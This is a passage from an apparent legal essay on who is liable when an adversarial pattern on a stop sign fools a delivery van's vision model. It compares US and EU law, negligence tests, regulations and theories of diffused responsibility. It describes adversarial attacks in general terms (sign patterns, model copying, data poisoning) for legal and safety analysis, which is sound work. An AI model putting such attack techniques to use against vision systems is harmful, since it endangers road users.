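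The best-known suits over cars that hackers can control ended without a ruling on whether the attacker's act relieves the maker. In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2015), a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by car owners because the risk that someone would hack their cars was too speculative. *Flynn v. FCA* followed a 2015 demonstration in which two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a public road. The owners said they had overpaid for vulnerable vehicles, but in 2022 an appeals court held that they could not sue in federal court because they had no adequate evidence of a financial loss. No attacker had injured any of these claimants. An injured claimant such as the cyclist would not face this obstacle, but an American owner who learns of a weakness may have to wait for an injury before a court will hear the case.

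Customers buy weapon scanners to protect against attackers. In October 2022, a student at a school in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that the school's Evolv scanner had not detected. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv over its advertising in November 2024, and the settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The settlement did not determine who should compensate the injured student. In January 2025, a student shot and killed another at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school's Omnilert software, which looks for guns in camera footage, did not detect the pistol. The school district said this was because of the attacker's position relative to the cameras.

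No one has shown that either incident involved an adversarial input. Concealment keeps information from the sensor, so if a coat hides a gun from every camera, even a perfect model can't find it. With an adversarial pattern, the sensor receives the information but the model misreads it, as when a print on the coat makes the software overlook a gun in plain view. The distinction is less clear for a walk-through scanner, which is meant to find knives inside bags. A missed knife is usually an ordinary error, and the claim will be about the scanner's accuracy and what the seller promised. But if someone experimented until he found an arrangement of objects that the scanner always passed, that arrangement would be an adversarial input.

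A scanner company could hardly claim that an armed attacker was unforeseeable. Its better argument is that its product did not make anyone less safe. The cities suing Kia and Hyundai cited a rule that can help claimants here. Under that rule, someone who takes on a service that protects other people may be liable if carelessness in providing it increases their risk. A scanner that misses a knife may leave students no worse off than they would be without a scanner. But if the school had dismissed its guards because it trusted the scanner, the students would be worse off, and the company's argument would fail.

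### The European rule

Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, the cyclist would not have to argue about superseding cause. Article 13 provides that a company's liability is "not reduced or disallowed" when a defect and somebody else's act together cause the damage. The example in recital 55, part of the explanatory text, is a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. The company may still try to recover money from the stranger under national law, but the cyclist's claim does not depend on whether it succeeds.

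A court may reduce or refuse the cyclist's compensation if her own fault contributed to the injury. If her losses come to €500,000 and the court holds her 20 percent to blame for riding at night without lights, she would receive €400,000. The stranger's share of the blame would not reduce what the company owes her, even if it were far larger than anyone else's.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, so a European company would raise the attacker's act at that stage instead. It could argue that the public does not expect a van to withstand deliberate sabotage. That argument is harder to defend when the missing safeguard would also have detected a fallen sign.

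It is still doubtful whether a pattern on a sign exploits a "cybersecurity vulnerability" when nobody breaks into the van. A bag over the sign could have the same result even if the model had no flaw. But the attacker deliberately uses a software weakness to control what the software does, and security professionals have tended to treat such weaknesses as vulnerabilities. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) note in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that CERT, a US centre that studies computer attacks, issued a vulnerability note about most machine-learning classifiers. A US government vulnerability database also lists an attack of this kind on a commercial email filter.

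The Directive does not define "vulnerability". The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 defines it as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include most actions that could disrupt a computer system or harm other people through it. A pattern on a sign could count as a cyber threat. However, neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act's detailed cybersecurity requirements cover ordinary road vehicles, so a court could use them only as a guide.

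The answer makes no difference under Article 13, because the article covers any act or omission by a third party and does not mention hacking. It matters more when the cyclist is trying to prove the defect, because the presumption against the company would apply if the company had ignored a binding cybersecurity rule about such patterns.

### What the stranger is liable for

None of this excuses the stranger. Tampering with a road sign is an offence in itself, and he could face much more serious charges if he meant to hurt someone or did not care whether he did. In 1997 a Florida jury convicted three young people of manslaughter over a crash that killed three teenagers at a junction where the stop sign was missing. An appeals court later overturned the convictions because of how the prosecution had argued its case. The cyclist could also sue the stranger for her injuries, but he may have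 no money, and like the Tylenol poisoner, he may never be found.

It is less clear whether the attacker has committed a computer crime. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. It also forbids knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" to damage a computer without authorisation. Calo and colleagues tested the statute on several imagined attacks, including their own version of the stop sign accident, and found the arguments about equally strong on each side.

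A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmits information to the car. American courts have read the statute broadly when public safety was at stake, and one applied it to a man who jammed a police radio system. The defence could answer that the stranger did not bypass any security measure and that the car's camera was meant to look at signs. In another case, a player found that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register a win. The court declined to call that hacking because he had not bypassed any protection.

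The strongest reason for caution about calling sign alteration hacking is that the statute might then cover other acts too. Calo and colleagues compare the person who alters a sign with a shoplifter whose make-up fools a shop's face recognition system. Both change something in the world so that a camera will misread it, though the two acts seem morally far apart. If altering the sign is hacking, a traveller who wears such make-up at an airport might be a hacker too. The statute also punishes attempts, and it is unclear whether someone who defaces a sign has attempted to attack every car that passes it.

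The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who was paid to search a licence plate database. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they merely use the open parts for a bad reason. The stop sign case depends more on the damage provision, which the Court did not have to apply. But the majority described the damage the statute addresses as technological harm, such as corrupted files. A sticker does not corrupt files, so the ruling makes a hacking charge against the stranger somewhat harder to sustain.

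That matters for his sentence, because serious or repeated offences under the statute can carry up to 20 years in prison. It makes little difference to the cyclist, who can sue him under ordinary injury law and can't use the statute against the company, since it creates no liability for designing vulnerable software. Calo and colleagues want regulators to consider failing to anticipate such tricks as irresponsible as poor security, and suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could do so without deciding that tricking a machine is hacking it. A company that says nobody hacked its van has therefore not answered the cyclist's claim.

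### The risk to researchers who test products

Most of what the public knows about these weaknesses comes from outsiders who tested the products. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exemption for research, and both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. In 2018 Calo's group warned that a broad reading of the act might deter such tests.

Two years later, Siva Kumar and colleagues considered the main types of attack, using the example of a researcher who pays for an online image recognition service and sends it queries. Sending altered pictures to get wrong answers probably broke neither of the provisions they examined, because it bypassed no barrier and didn't impair the service. Copying the model through many queries, as someone preparing a transfer attack might well want to do, was riskier, because federal appeals courts were then split four to three on whether it was a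 crime to use a computer for an improper purpose, for example in breach of its terms of service. Poisoning the service's training data probably counted as damage in every circuit.

They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading, which it did in *Van Buren*. They also expected this to improve security, because companies could no longer rely on terms of service, which criminals ignore even though honest researchers obey them. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the statute for good-faith security research.

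Researchers still face some legal risk. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can close off part of a computer, and the Department's policy does not stop a company from suing. The policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it covers a researcher who fools a classifier only if prosecutors regard the weakness as one.

Physical attacks are among the safer attacks to test. A researcher can buy or rent the car, print a sign and drive past it on private land, as Wang's team did on the roof of a car park, without breaking into any software. They would most obviously get into trouble by putting the pattern on a real sign on a public road.

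### Proving that the input was adversarial

By the time anyone investigates the accident, the stranger may have removed his pattern from the sign, or the road authority may have cleaned it off. Investigators would then need the van's own records, including the footage as well as the model's labels. The European Parliament and Council intended courts to presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to keep such records and it has no means of doing so.

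With the footage and the exact version of the model, an expert can replay the approach to the junction. If the model misses the sign, the expert can edit out the pattern and try again, preferably many times with slightly different light and angles. If the model now finds the sign, the pattern was a factual cause of the miss. That does not show that anyone designed the pattern to fool the model, because ordinary graffiti occasionally does so by accident.

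When a van misses a defaced sign, the probability that someone designed the defacement to fool its vision model depends heavily on how common such attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 50 defaced signs carries a designed pattern, and that these patterns cause a miss 90 percent of the time, while ordinary graffiti does so 0.5 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 defaced signs, 200 carry designed patterns and cause 180 misses, while the other 9,800 cause 49. If we know only that the van missed a defaced sign, the probability that the pattern was designed is 180 out of 229, or about 79 percent. That is enough for a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, but not for a criminal conviction. If only 1 in 1,000 defaced signs carries a designed pattern, the probability falls to about 15 percent.

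Investigators would therefore look for evidence that accidental graffiti would not produce. They could compare the pattern with published ones. They could also test it on freely available models, since a pattern that an attacker had prepared on one of them would probably fool that model unusually reliably. A second sign with the same pattern would also help. In the Tylenol case, investigators found another poisoned bottle in a nearby shop. It came from a different batch and factory, which pointed strongly to a local criminal rather than a production fault.

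The cyclist may not need to prove that the pattern on the stop sign was an attack on the model. If she claims that the van should have had a second way of detecting stop signs, it doesn't matter whether an attacker or an ordinary vandal defaced this one. The company needs the proof more, because it wants to blame a deliberate attack, but the proof could also hurt its case. The company would have to show that the pattern exploited the type of weakness that its own engineer had reported eight months earlier.

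## What reasonable care requires of a developer

If the cyclist can't prove that the van was defective, she can still argue that the company was negligent. A negligence claim concerns what people did and knew rather than the state of the van, so the engineer's report would be her best evidence, even though it matters only indirectly to a defect claim.

In both the United States and England, the injured cyclist would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the defendant's position. Few judges would doubt that a company running vans on public roads owes cyclists a duty of care, so the dispute would mostly be about the standard.

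Careful testing can defeat a negligence claim, but it does not by itself protect a maker against a defect claim. In the United States the difference is smaller for design defects, because the test that weighs a design's risks against its benefits is close to the test for a designer's conduct. Negligence also covers some suppliers that product liability may not, such as a British firm that delivers its model only as a download. But to win in negligence the cyclist has to prove fault, and the presumptions in the new European Directive won't help her do it.

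### Weighing the cost of care

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, it is careless to leave out a precaution if

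B < P × L.

Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded harbour.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a developer has to compare their cost with the expected reduction in harm. Suppose a manufacturer has 500,000 vehicles on the road, and attackers cause an average of 0.5 crashes a year, each costing $10 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year. Cross-checking the camera against a second source would prevent 80 percent of these crashes and cost $3 million a year, or $6 per vehicle. Reasonable care requires the cross-check because it would prevent $4 million in harm a year, which is more than it costs. If attacks were a tenth as frequent, it would prevent only $400,000 in harm a year, and reasonable care would not require it.

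| Attack-caused crashes per year | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Does care require the cross-check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one every 2 years) | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 0.375 (one every 2 years and 8 months) | $3 million | $3 million | Break-even |
| 0.05 (one every 20 years) | $0.4 million | $3 million | No |

What reasonable care requires of a developer depends on how often people try to attack machine-learning systems on public roads. Nobody has measured this, although researchers have measured how often attacks work when someone tries them.

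A manufacturer can't learn much from the absence of attack-caused crashes either. If they happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). At 0.5 crashes a year, a manufacturer would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing none in two years. It would need about eight years without one to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below the break-even point of 0.375 a year. That assumes that investigators recognise every such crash and that the rate stays constant. But a rate can rise sharply, as thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars did after about nine years with little sign of a problem.

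Near misses would provide evidence sooner. If a vehicle records each time its camera and map disagree about a stop sign, engineers can check the pictures and count how many signs someone has altered. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) recommended designing systems to support this kind of investigation, with logs and attack alerts. A company without such records would be poorly placed to argue in court that attacks were too rare to matter.

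The attack rate also matters less if the precaution has other benefits. At the lower rate in the table, the cross-check costs $2.6 million more than it saves. If it also prevented about one crash caused by mud or branches hiding a sign every four years, the savings would cover the difference.

In the stop sign case, the managers might say that the real cost of the cross-check was the delay to the launch. Suppose that waiting six months for it would have cost the manufacturer $20 million. At the higher attack rate, six months without the check adds only $2 million of expected harm, so it could be reasonable to launch first and add the check six months later. But after the launch, the company no longer saves anything on delay. It has to compare the continuing danger with the cost of the check itself, and the managers would need another reason for every further month of postponement. They would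 also have to explain why they took no cheaper measures in the meantime, such as routing the vans away from junctions with a poor view.

American juries rarely do this arithmetic, and a company that does it on paper takes a risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, partly because managers had known of inexpensive improvements and rejected them to save money. Critics say the formula lets a company buy the right to injure strangers, who get no share of the savings. But no vehicle is perfectly safe, and a manufacturer that refuses to compare costs with injuries still makes the trade-off, but without examining it.

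English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball injured a woman on the road outside a ground. Balls had reached the road perhaps six times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In the second *Wagon Mound* case (1967), about an oil spill that caught fire in Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council added that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk without a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. A company that has never seen an attack could rely on *Bolton*, but not if the fix was cheap and an engineer had proposed it to managers.

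### What other companies do

The company would probably also argue that its competitors' vans had no better protection. Courts accept an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't treat it as conclusive.

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs lost barges loaded with coal in a gale off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not yet supply receivers, but Hand still held these owners liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

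Industry custom is still useful evidence for both sides. If every competitor had tried a cross-check and dropped it because it caused too many needless stops, a jury should hear about it. A company that falls below its industry's usual practice has much more to justify. Three of the four production cars that Wang's team tested stored the signs they detected, so a van maker that left out sign memory would need a good reason.

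In 2018, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues imagined a consumer drone that causes damage after an adversarial input fools its image recognition. They asked whether the manufacturer would be negligent if it had used the best system available, which would still make some errors. They could not say, partly because no industry had an established standard or practice for protecting against adversarial inputs, so courts had nothing against which to judge a developer's care. They asked researchers to publish comparable tests of attacks and defences so that standards of care could develop from them. RobustBench has since published such tests for models, but not for whole vehicles or medical devices.

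### The rules that exist now

Regulators and standards bodies have written a great deal since 2018. A rule can require a result, such as a maximum braking distance; a process, such as a risk assessment; or only documents, such as a test report. Few of the rules that might apply to adversarial inputs require a result, and those that do define it loosely.

| Rule | Force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
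| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly on vehicles | A result, with no figure |
| US vehicle cybersecurity guidance | Voluntary | A process |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding on new vehicles in the EU | A process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | A process and a written safety argument |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding for approval in the EU | A result for the whole vehicle, plus a process |
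| Draft UN rules on automated driving | Not binding as a draft | A process and a written safety argument |
| US guidance on medical devices with AI | Voluntary, with some binding duties by statute | Mostly documents |

The most explicit rule is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. The rest of the Act's high-risk chapter is mostly about organisation and paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the chapter into 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering judged that 31 percent directly addressed a risk specific to AI, while 46 percent required a process and 23 percent required documents. In Article 15, six of the eight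 requirements directly addressed an AI-specific risk. The 31 percent is approximate, because the raters all came from one institution and agreed least about which requirements addressed AI-specific risks.

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in biometrics and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. A manufacturer can keep selling new units of a model already on the market without meeting the new rules, unless it significantly changes the design. It might therefore hesitate to make major improvements to an older product.

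The van company would not have to comply with Article 15 even after those dates, because the EU's type-approval laws for motor vehicles are listed in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and Article 15 is not one of them, according to a marked-up copy of the amended Act published by Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm. The articles that do apply include instructions to the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Article 15's requirements may therefore eventually apply to vans, in whatever form the Commission chooses.

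In the United States, the closest equivalent for vehicles is *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), guidance from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. It advises manufacturers to consider the risks of "road sign modification" and of deliberately triggered false positives in machine learning. The footnotes cite McAfee's experiment with tape on a speed limit sign and the Tencent lab's work on Tesla's Autopilot, so a company that read the guidance would have had references to both. NHTSA also recommends designing out unreasonable risks to safety-critical systems and giving primary consideration to the safety of occupants and other road users. It further recommends making sure that a vehicle acts safely even when an attack succeeds, which favours a cross-check over a hardened model.

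The guidance is voluntary, but it can still influence a jury. When the first edition came out in 2016, the law firm Bowman and Brooke predicted in *NHTSA Vehicle Cybersecurity Best Practices* that plaintiffs and their experts would "surely" present the guidance as the minimum standard of care. The company could answer that NHTSA only asked it to consider the risk, and that it did so. That answer would be stronger if the company had recorded a reason for postponing the fix other than the launch date.

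UN Regulation 155 has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type, take proportionate measures against them and test those measures. An annex lists threats such as interference with sensors but does not mention altered road signs. But the manufacturer must also address other relevant risks, so if an altered sign counts as a cyber threat at all, the manufacturer would find it hard to leave an engineer's report of one out of the assessment.

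The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A developer that follows it sets safety requirements for the AI component, checks the training data, tests the component and writes an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document does not specify a minimum level of adversarial robustness. It is also provisional, issued to meet an urgent need, and the organization must replace or withdraw it within six years.

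The European rules for fully automated vehicles, which would cover a driverless delivery van, come closest to specifying a measurable result. Their technical specifications for approving driving systems date from 2022 and remain separate under a recent amendment (European Union, 2026). They suggest a benchmark of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can propose a different measure. If the 500,000 vehicles in the earlier example each ran for 1,000 hours a year, the benchmark would allow 50 deaths a year. One attack-caused crash every two years would hardly affect that total, even if it killed someone, so a manufacturer could meet the benchmark without doing anything about adversarial inputs.

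UN negotiators prepared a global regulation on automated driving for a vote in June 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to present a structured argument that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, have its safety management audited, and report what happens in service.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices lists "model evasion", or attacks with adversarial inputs, among the threats that a manufacturer should address when it applies to sell a device. Since 2023, a statute has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit plans for handling vulnerabilities and to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. Neither the guidance nor the statute sets a limit on how many altered scans a classifier may get wrong.

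A court now has plenty of material for judging how a developer worked, but very little for judging whether its product was robust enough. This matters less in the stop sign case because the company identified the risk, which is the first step in most of these processes, and then did nothing to address it.

### Is the wording too vague?

Article 15 may be the only one of these rules that requires a result and names adversarial inputs, but the word "appropriate" gives an engineer little guidance. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise the article for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds. They argue that robustness means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes to the input the system has to withstand. An engineer could test a system against a more specific rule, and a court could check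 the result. For example, the rule might require a sign reader to recognise 999 of every 1,000 stop signs in daylight from 50 metres when a printed pattern covers up to a fifth of the sign.

Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, found the same difficulty across the 23 duties in the Act that they linked to safety, security or robustness. Many of these duties depend on words such as "suitable", "effective" or "reasonably foreseeable". They suggest that developers write an argument connecting each duty to a defence and to the evidence that the defence works, and update it as new attacks appear. They had language models in mind, but a van maker could do the same. The document would also help a court by showing which attacks the developer considered and why it thought its protection was enough.

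Schnitzer and colleagues point out that European product laws usually set general requirements and leave the details to standards bodies, because the technology changes too quickly for legislation. This is a good reason to leave numbers out of a statute. If a legislature had written the best CIFAR-10 score of 2018 into law, the requirement would now be far below what the best models achieve.

The detailed standards are late, and the European Union gave their delay as one reason for the amendments in the Digital Omnibus. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough, since they are meant to cover every kind of AI system. They propose separate standards for each field, with a shared collection of tests that developers can add to. That seems the most practical way to define "appropriate", although somebody would still have to choose the threshold for each product.

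### How English courts might decide

Without a detailed standard, judges have to apply ordinary negligence law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It published a statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers only harm that the defendant did not intend.

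The statement's main conclusion is that judges can apply the law of negligence to AI without changing its principles, although the Law Gazette reports that the drafters knew of no case in which a court had done so. The statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two of the Taskforce's conclusions that could lead to different results in the stop sign case. Under the first, a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Under the second, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

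The company would rely on the first conclusion and call the stranger a bad actor. But he only changed the van's visual input. He did not control the van as a criminal controls a chatbot when misusing it to write a threatening letter, and the van kept driving itself as the company intended. The second conclusion therefore fits better, and a van that drives through a stop sign is a foreseeable danger. Even under the first conclusion, the cyclist could argue that the company had the power to prevent the accident and knew that it should.

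A&O Shearman's *AI liability* expects English courts to consider industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the developer tested it when they assess the standard of care. The Taskforce gives the example of professionals, who may be negligent if they fail to check that a system suits the task or fail to validate its outputs, and sometimes if they do not use AI when a competent colleague would have. The last point resembles *The T.J. Hooper*, in which the owners were at fault for leaving out a device they could easily have bought.

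The statement also says that a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter. Experts can run simulations to show what would probably have happened with different inputs or safeguards. The final version adds that, when several careless parties contributed to one injury, a claimant may have to show only that each contribution was material. If the supplier and the company had both been careless, neither could avoid liability simply by blaming the other.

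The Taskforce suggests that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks. This could discourage good practice, because a cautious lawyer might advise a client never to start sending them. A&O Shearman think the risk of being sued for not updating will probably outweigh this disincentive. Past updates make little difference to the van company's duty to cyclists, which it owes because it puts vans on the road.

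Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that people had asked whether the law may have a gap when AI causes harm even though the decision to use it was reasonable. Nobody is negligent in that case, and strict liability does not currently cover pure software. The cyclist could still bring a defect claim over the van, but a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic program supplied as an online service might have no claim against its developer.

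### Should compliance protect a developer?

In most of the United States, a developer that has complied with every applicable safety law can still be found negligent, because compliance is only evidence of reasonable care. Breaking a safety law often proves negligence by itself. Some companies would like compliance to be a complete defence.

American law already gives some medical devices nearly that much protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not use state law to challenge the safety of a design that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after its most rigorous review. The Court reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients who benefited from the device, while the regulator has to consider both. The same argument has some force for adversarial robustness. A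 jury that has just met the cyclist may give too little weight to the ordinary errors that a hardened model would have added. A company that knew in advance what it had to do could also plan for it, and would have a stronger reason to comply.

The protection in *Riegel* depends on that rigorous review, but most devices that contain AI reach the market by a quicker route, in which the maker shows that the device is similar to one already on sale. The Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance by this route does not generally block such claims.

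Compliance is hard to justify as a complete defence when the rules demand only a process. A company could identify the stop sign weakness, enter it in a register, classify it as low priority and still be in compliance on the day of the accident. New attacks also appear faster than committees can revise a standard, so a developer could keep complying for years after everyone in the field knew that the required protection no longer worked.

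Who writes a standard also matters. Experts from 82 companies and 16 countries contributed to ISO/SAE 21434, the main international standard on vehicle cybersecurity. That gives it technical credibility, but the companies would also benefit from an undemanding text. The Center for Auto Safety (2021), a US consumer group, objected that NHTSA had relied exclusively on voluntary standards from the car industry instead of learning from aviation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises a similar concern that industry's role in setting standards under the AI Act could dilute the limits on AI agents. Neither objection shows that a particular standard is too weak. Regulators need the industry's expertise, and it is easier to accept its help with a standard if courts remain free to find that the standard required too little.

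Texas compromises by presuming that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if it complied with a mandatory federal safety standard on the risk in question. The claimant can defeat the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. A similar rule would suit adversarial robustness if the standard set a testable result and a company lost the protection once it knew of a serious weakness that the test had missed. The van company could not use the Texas presumption today because no mandatory federal standard covers adversarial inputs.

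## How responsibility divides among suppliers, makers and operators

The van company and its supplier will both deny responsibility for the cyclist's injuries. The supplier can say that the company chose to rely on a single camera. The company's managers can say that the supplier sold them a weak model, and both can say that the remote operator should have braked. Each claim may be partly true, but if everyone accepts all of them, nobody is held responsible for the accident.

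### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm and none seems responsible for all of it. *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education, credits the term to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. A responsibility gap arises when nobody had the knowledge or control that blame requires. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced that term in 2004, in an article about machines that keep learning in use, so their makers can't predict what they will do.

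The problem of many hands and a responsibility gap look the same to an injured person, because in both cases nobody comes forward to take responsibility. Investigators can usually tell them apart. When the problem is many hands, they find several people at fault, and the hard part is deciding how much each fault matters. In a responsibility gap, they find only people who acted reasonably given what they knew.

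| In the stop sign case | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Published attacks on this type of model, and perhaps its own test results | Harden the model or warn its customers |
| Engineer | A printed pattern could hide a stop sign from the model | Report it, which the engineer did |
| Managers | What the engineer had reported | Pay for the fix or delay the launch |
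| Remote operator | Perhaps nothing about the weakness | Brake, if there was time |
| Stranger | Presumably what the pattern might do | Leave the sign alone |

When a weakness is known, many people share responsibility for it. The managers knew about it because they had read the report, and they had control because they set the launch date. Others had some knowledge and some control.

Responsibility is less obvious when knowledge is scattered. Suppose the supplier knew that patterns could fool its model but assumed that every customer would add a second check. The company knew that its vans had no second check but assumed that the supplier had dealt with the patterns. Neither firm knew that the van as a whole was dangerous, but this would not create a responsibility gap, because both would be to blame for failing to ask. The weakness was in the published literature, so both had good reason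 to ask, and one email would have revealed the danger.

The first victim of an attack that nobody had imagined could still have no one to hold responsible. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that some machine-learning systems can cause legally unforeseeable harm. Harm from printed patterns on stop signs is foreseeable, because researchers have been publishing such attacks since 2017.

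### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised them for machine learning.

The first barrier to accountability is "many hands", which Nissenbaum found at four levels. Companies produce software without putting one person in charge of every decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, each program depends on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in how it fits with the software. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning lengthens the chain of contributors. One group may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it in use, and many developers start from a general-purpose model that a large technology company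 has already trained. If the supplier in the stop sign case started from such a model, part of the weakness could come from people who knew nothing about the van. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that engineers can solve.

The second barrier is the habit of treating errors, or "bugs", as inevitable. If every large program has bugs, an injury from one of them looks like bad luck. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible, because a classifier's errors are statistical and even a very good classifier makes some. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. When it gets a patient's scan wrong, the developers can say this is one of the 6 errors in 100 they had predicted. If the patient rejects that explanation, they can call the error a bug, then go back to the error rate if she rejects that too.

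The same argument is weaker for the van company, even though no known method makes a model immune to adversarial inputs. The company's error rate describes ordinary signs. A model that misses 1 ordinary sign in 10,000 may miss 90 percent of signs that carry a pattern designed to fool it, and the stranger chooses which sign to alter. A cyclist at that junction can learn almost nothing about her risk from the average. A second check could also have caught the model's error before it led to an accident.

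People's views of which errors are inevitable also change. Now that programmers have better tools for finding bugs, some errors they used to excuse are considered sloppy work. Cooper and colleagues give the example of unfair discrimination by algorithms. Computer scientists could have dismissed it as an unavoidable result of biased data, but many came to expect developers to correct for it. Cooper and colleagues want computer scientists to treat robustness the same way.

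The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because a bullet is a cause of the death but intends nothing. The fourth is ownership without liability: companies claim strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. They also describe car and robot makers who blame the user, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

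### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the computer handed control to the crew. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft that they mainly had to monitor. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news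 reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave much less attention to the sensors. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way to see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident. She is writing about public perception rather than legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence official findings.

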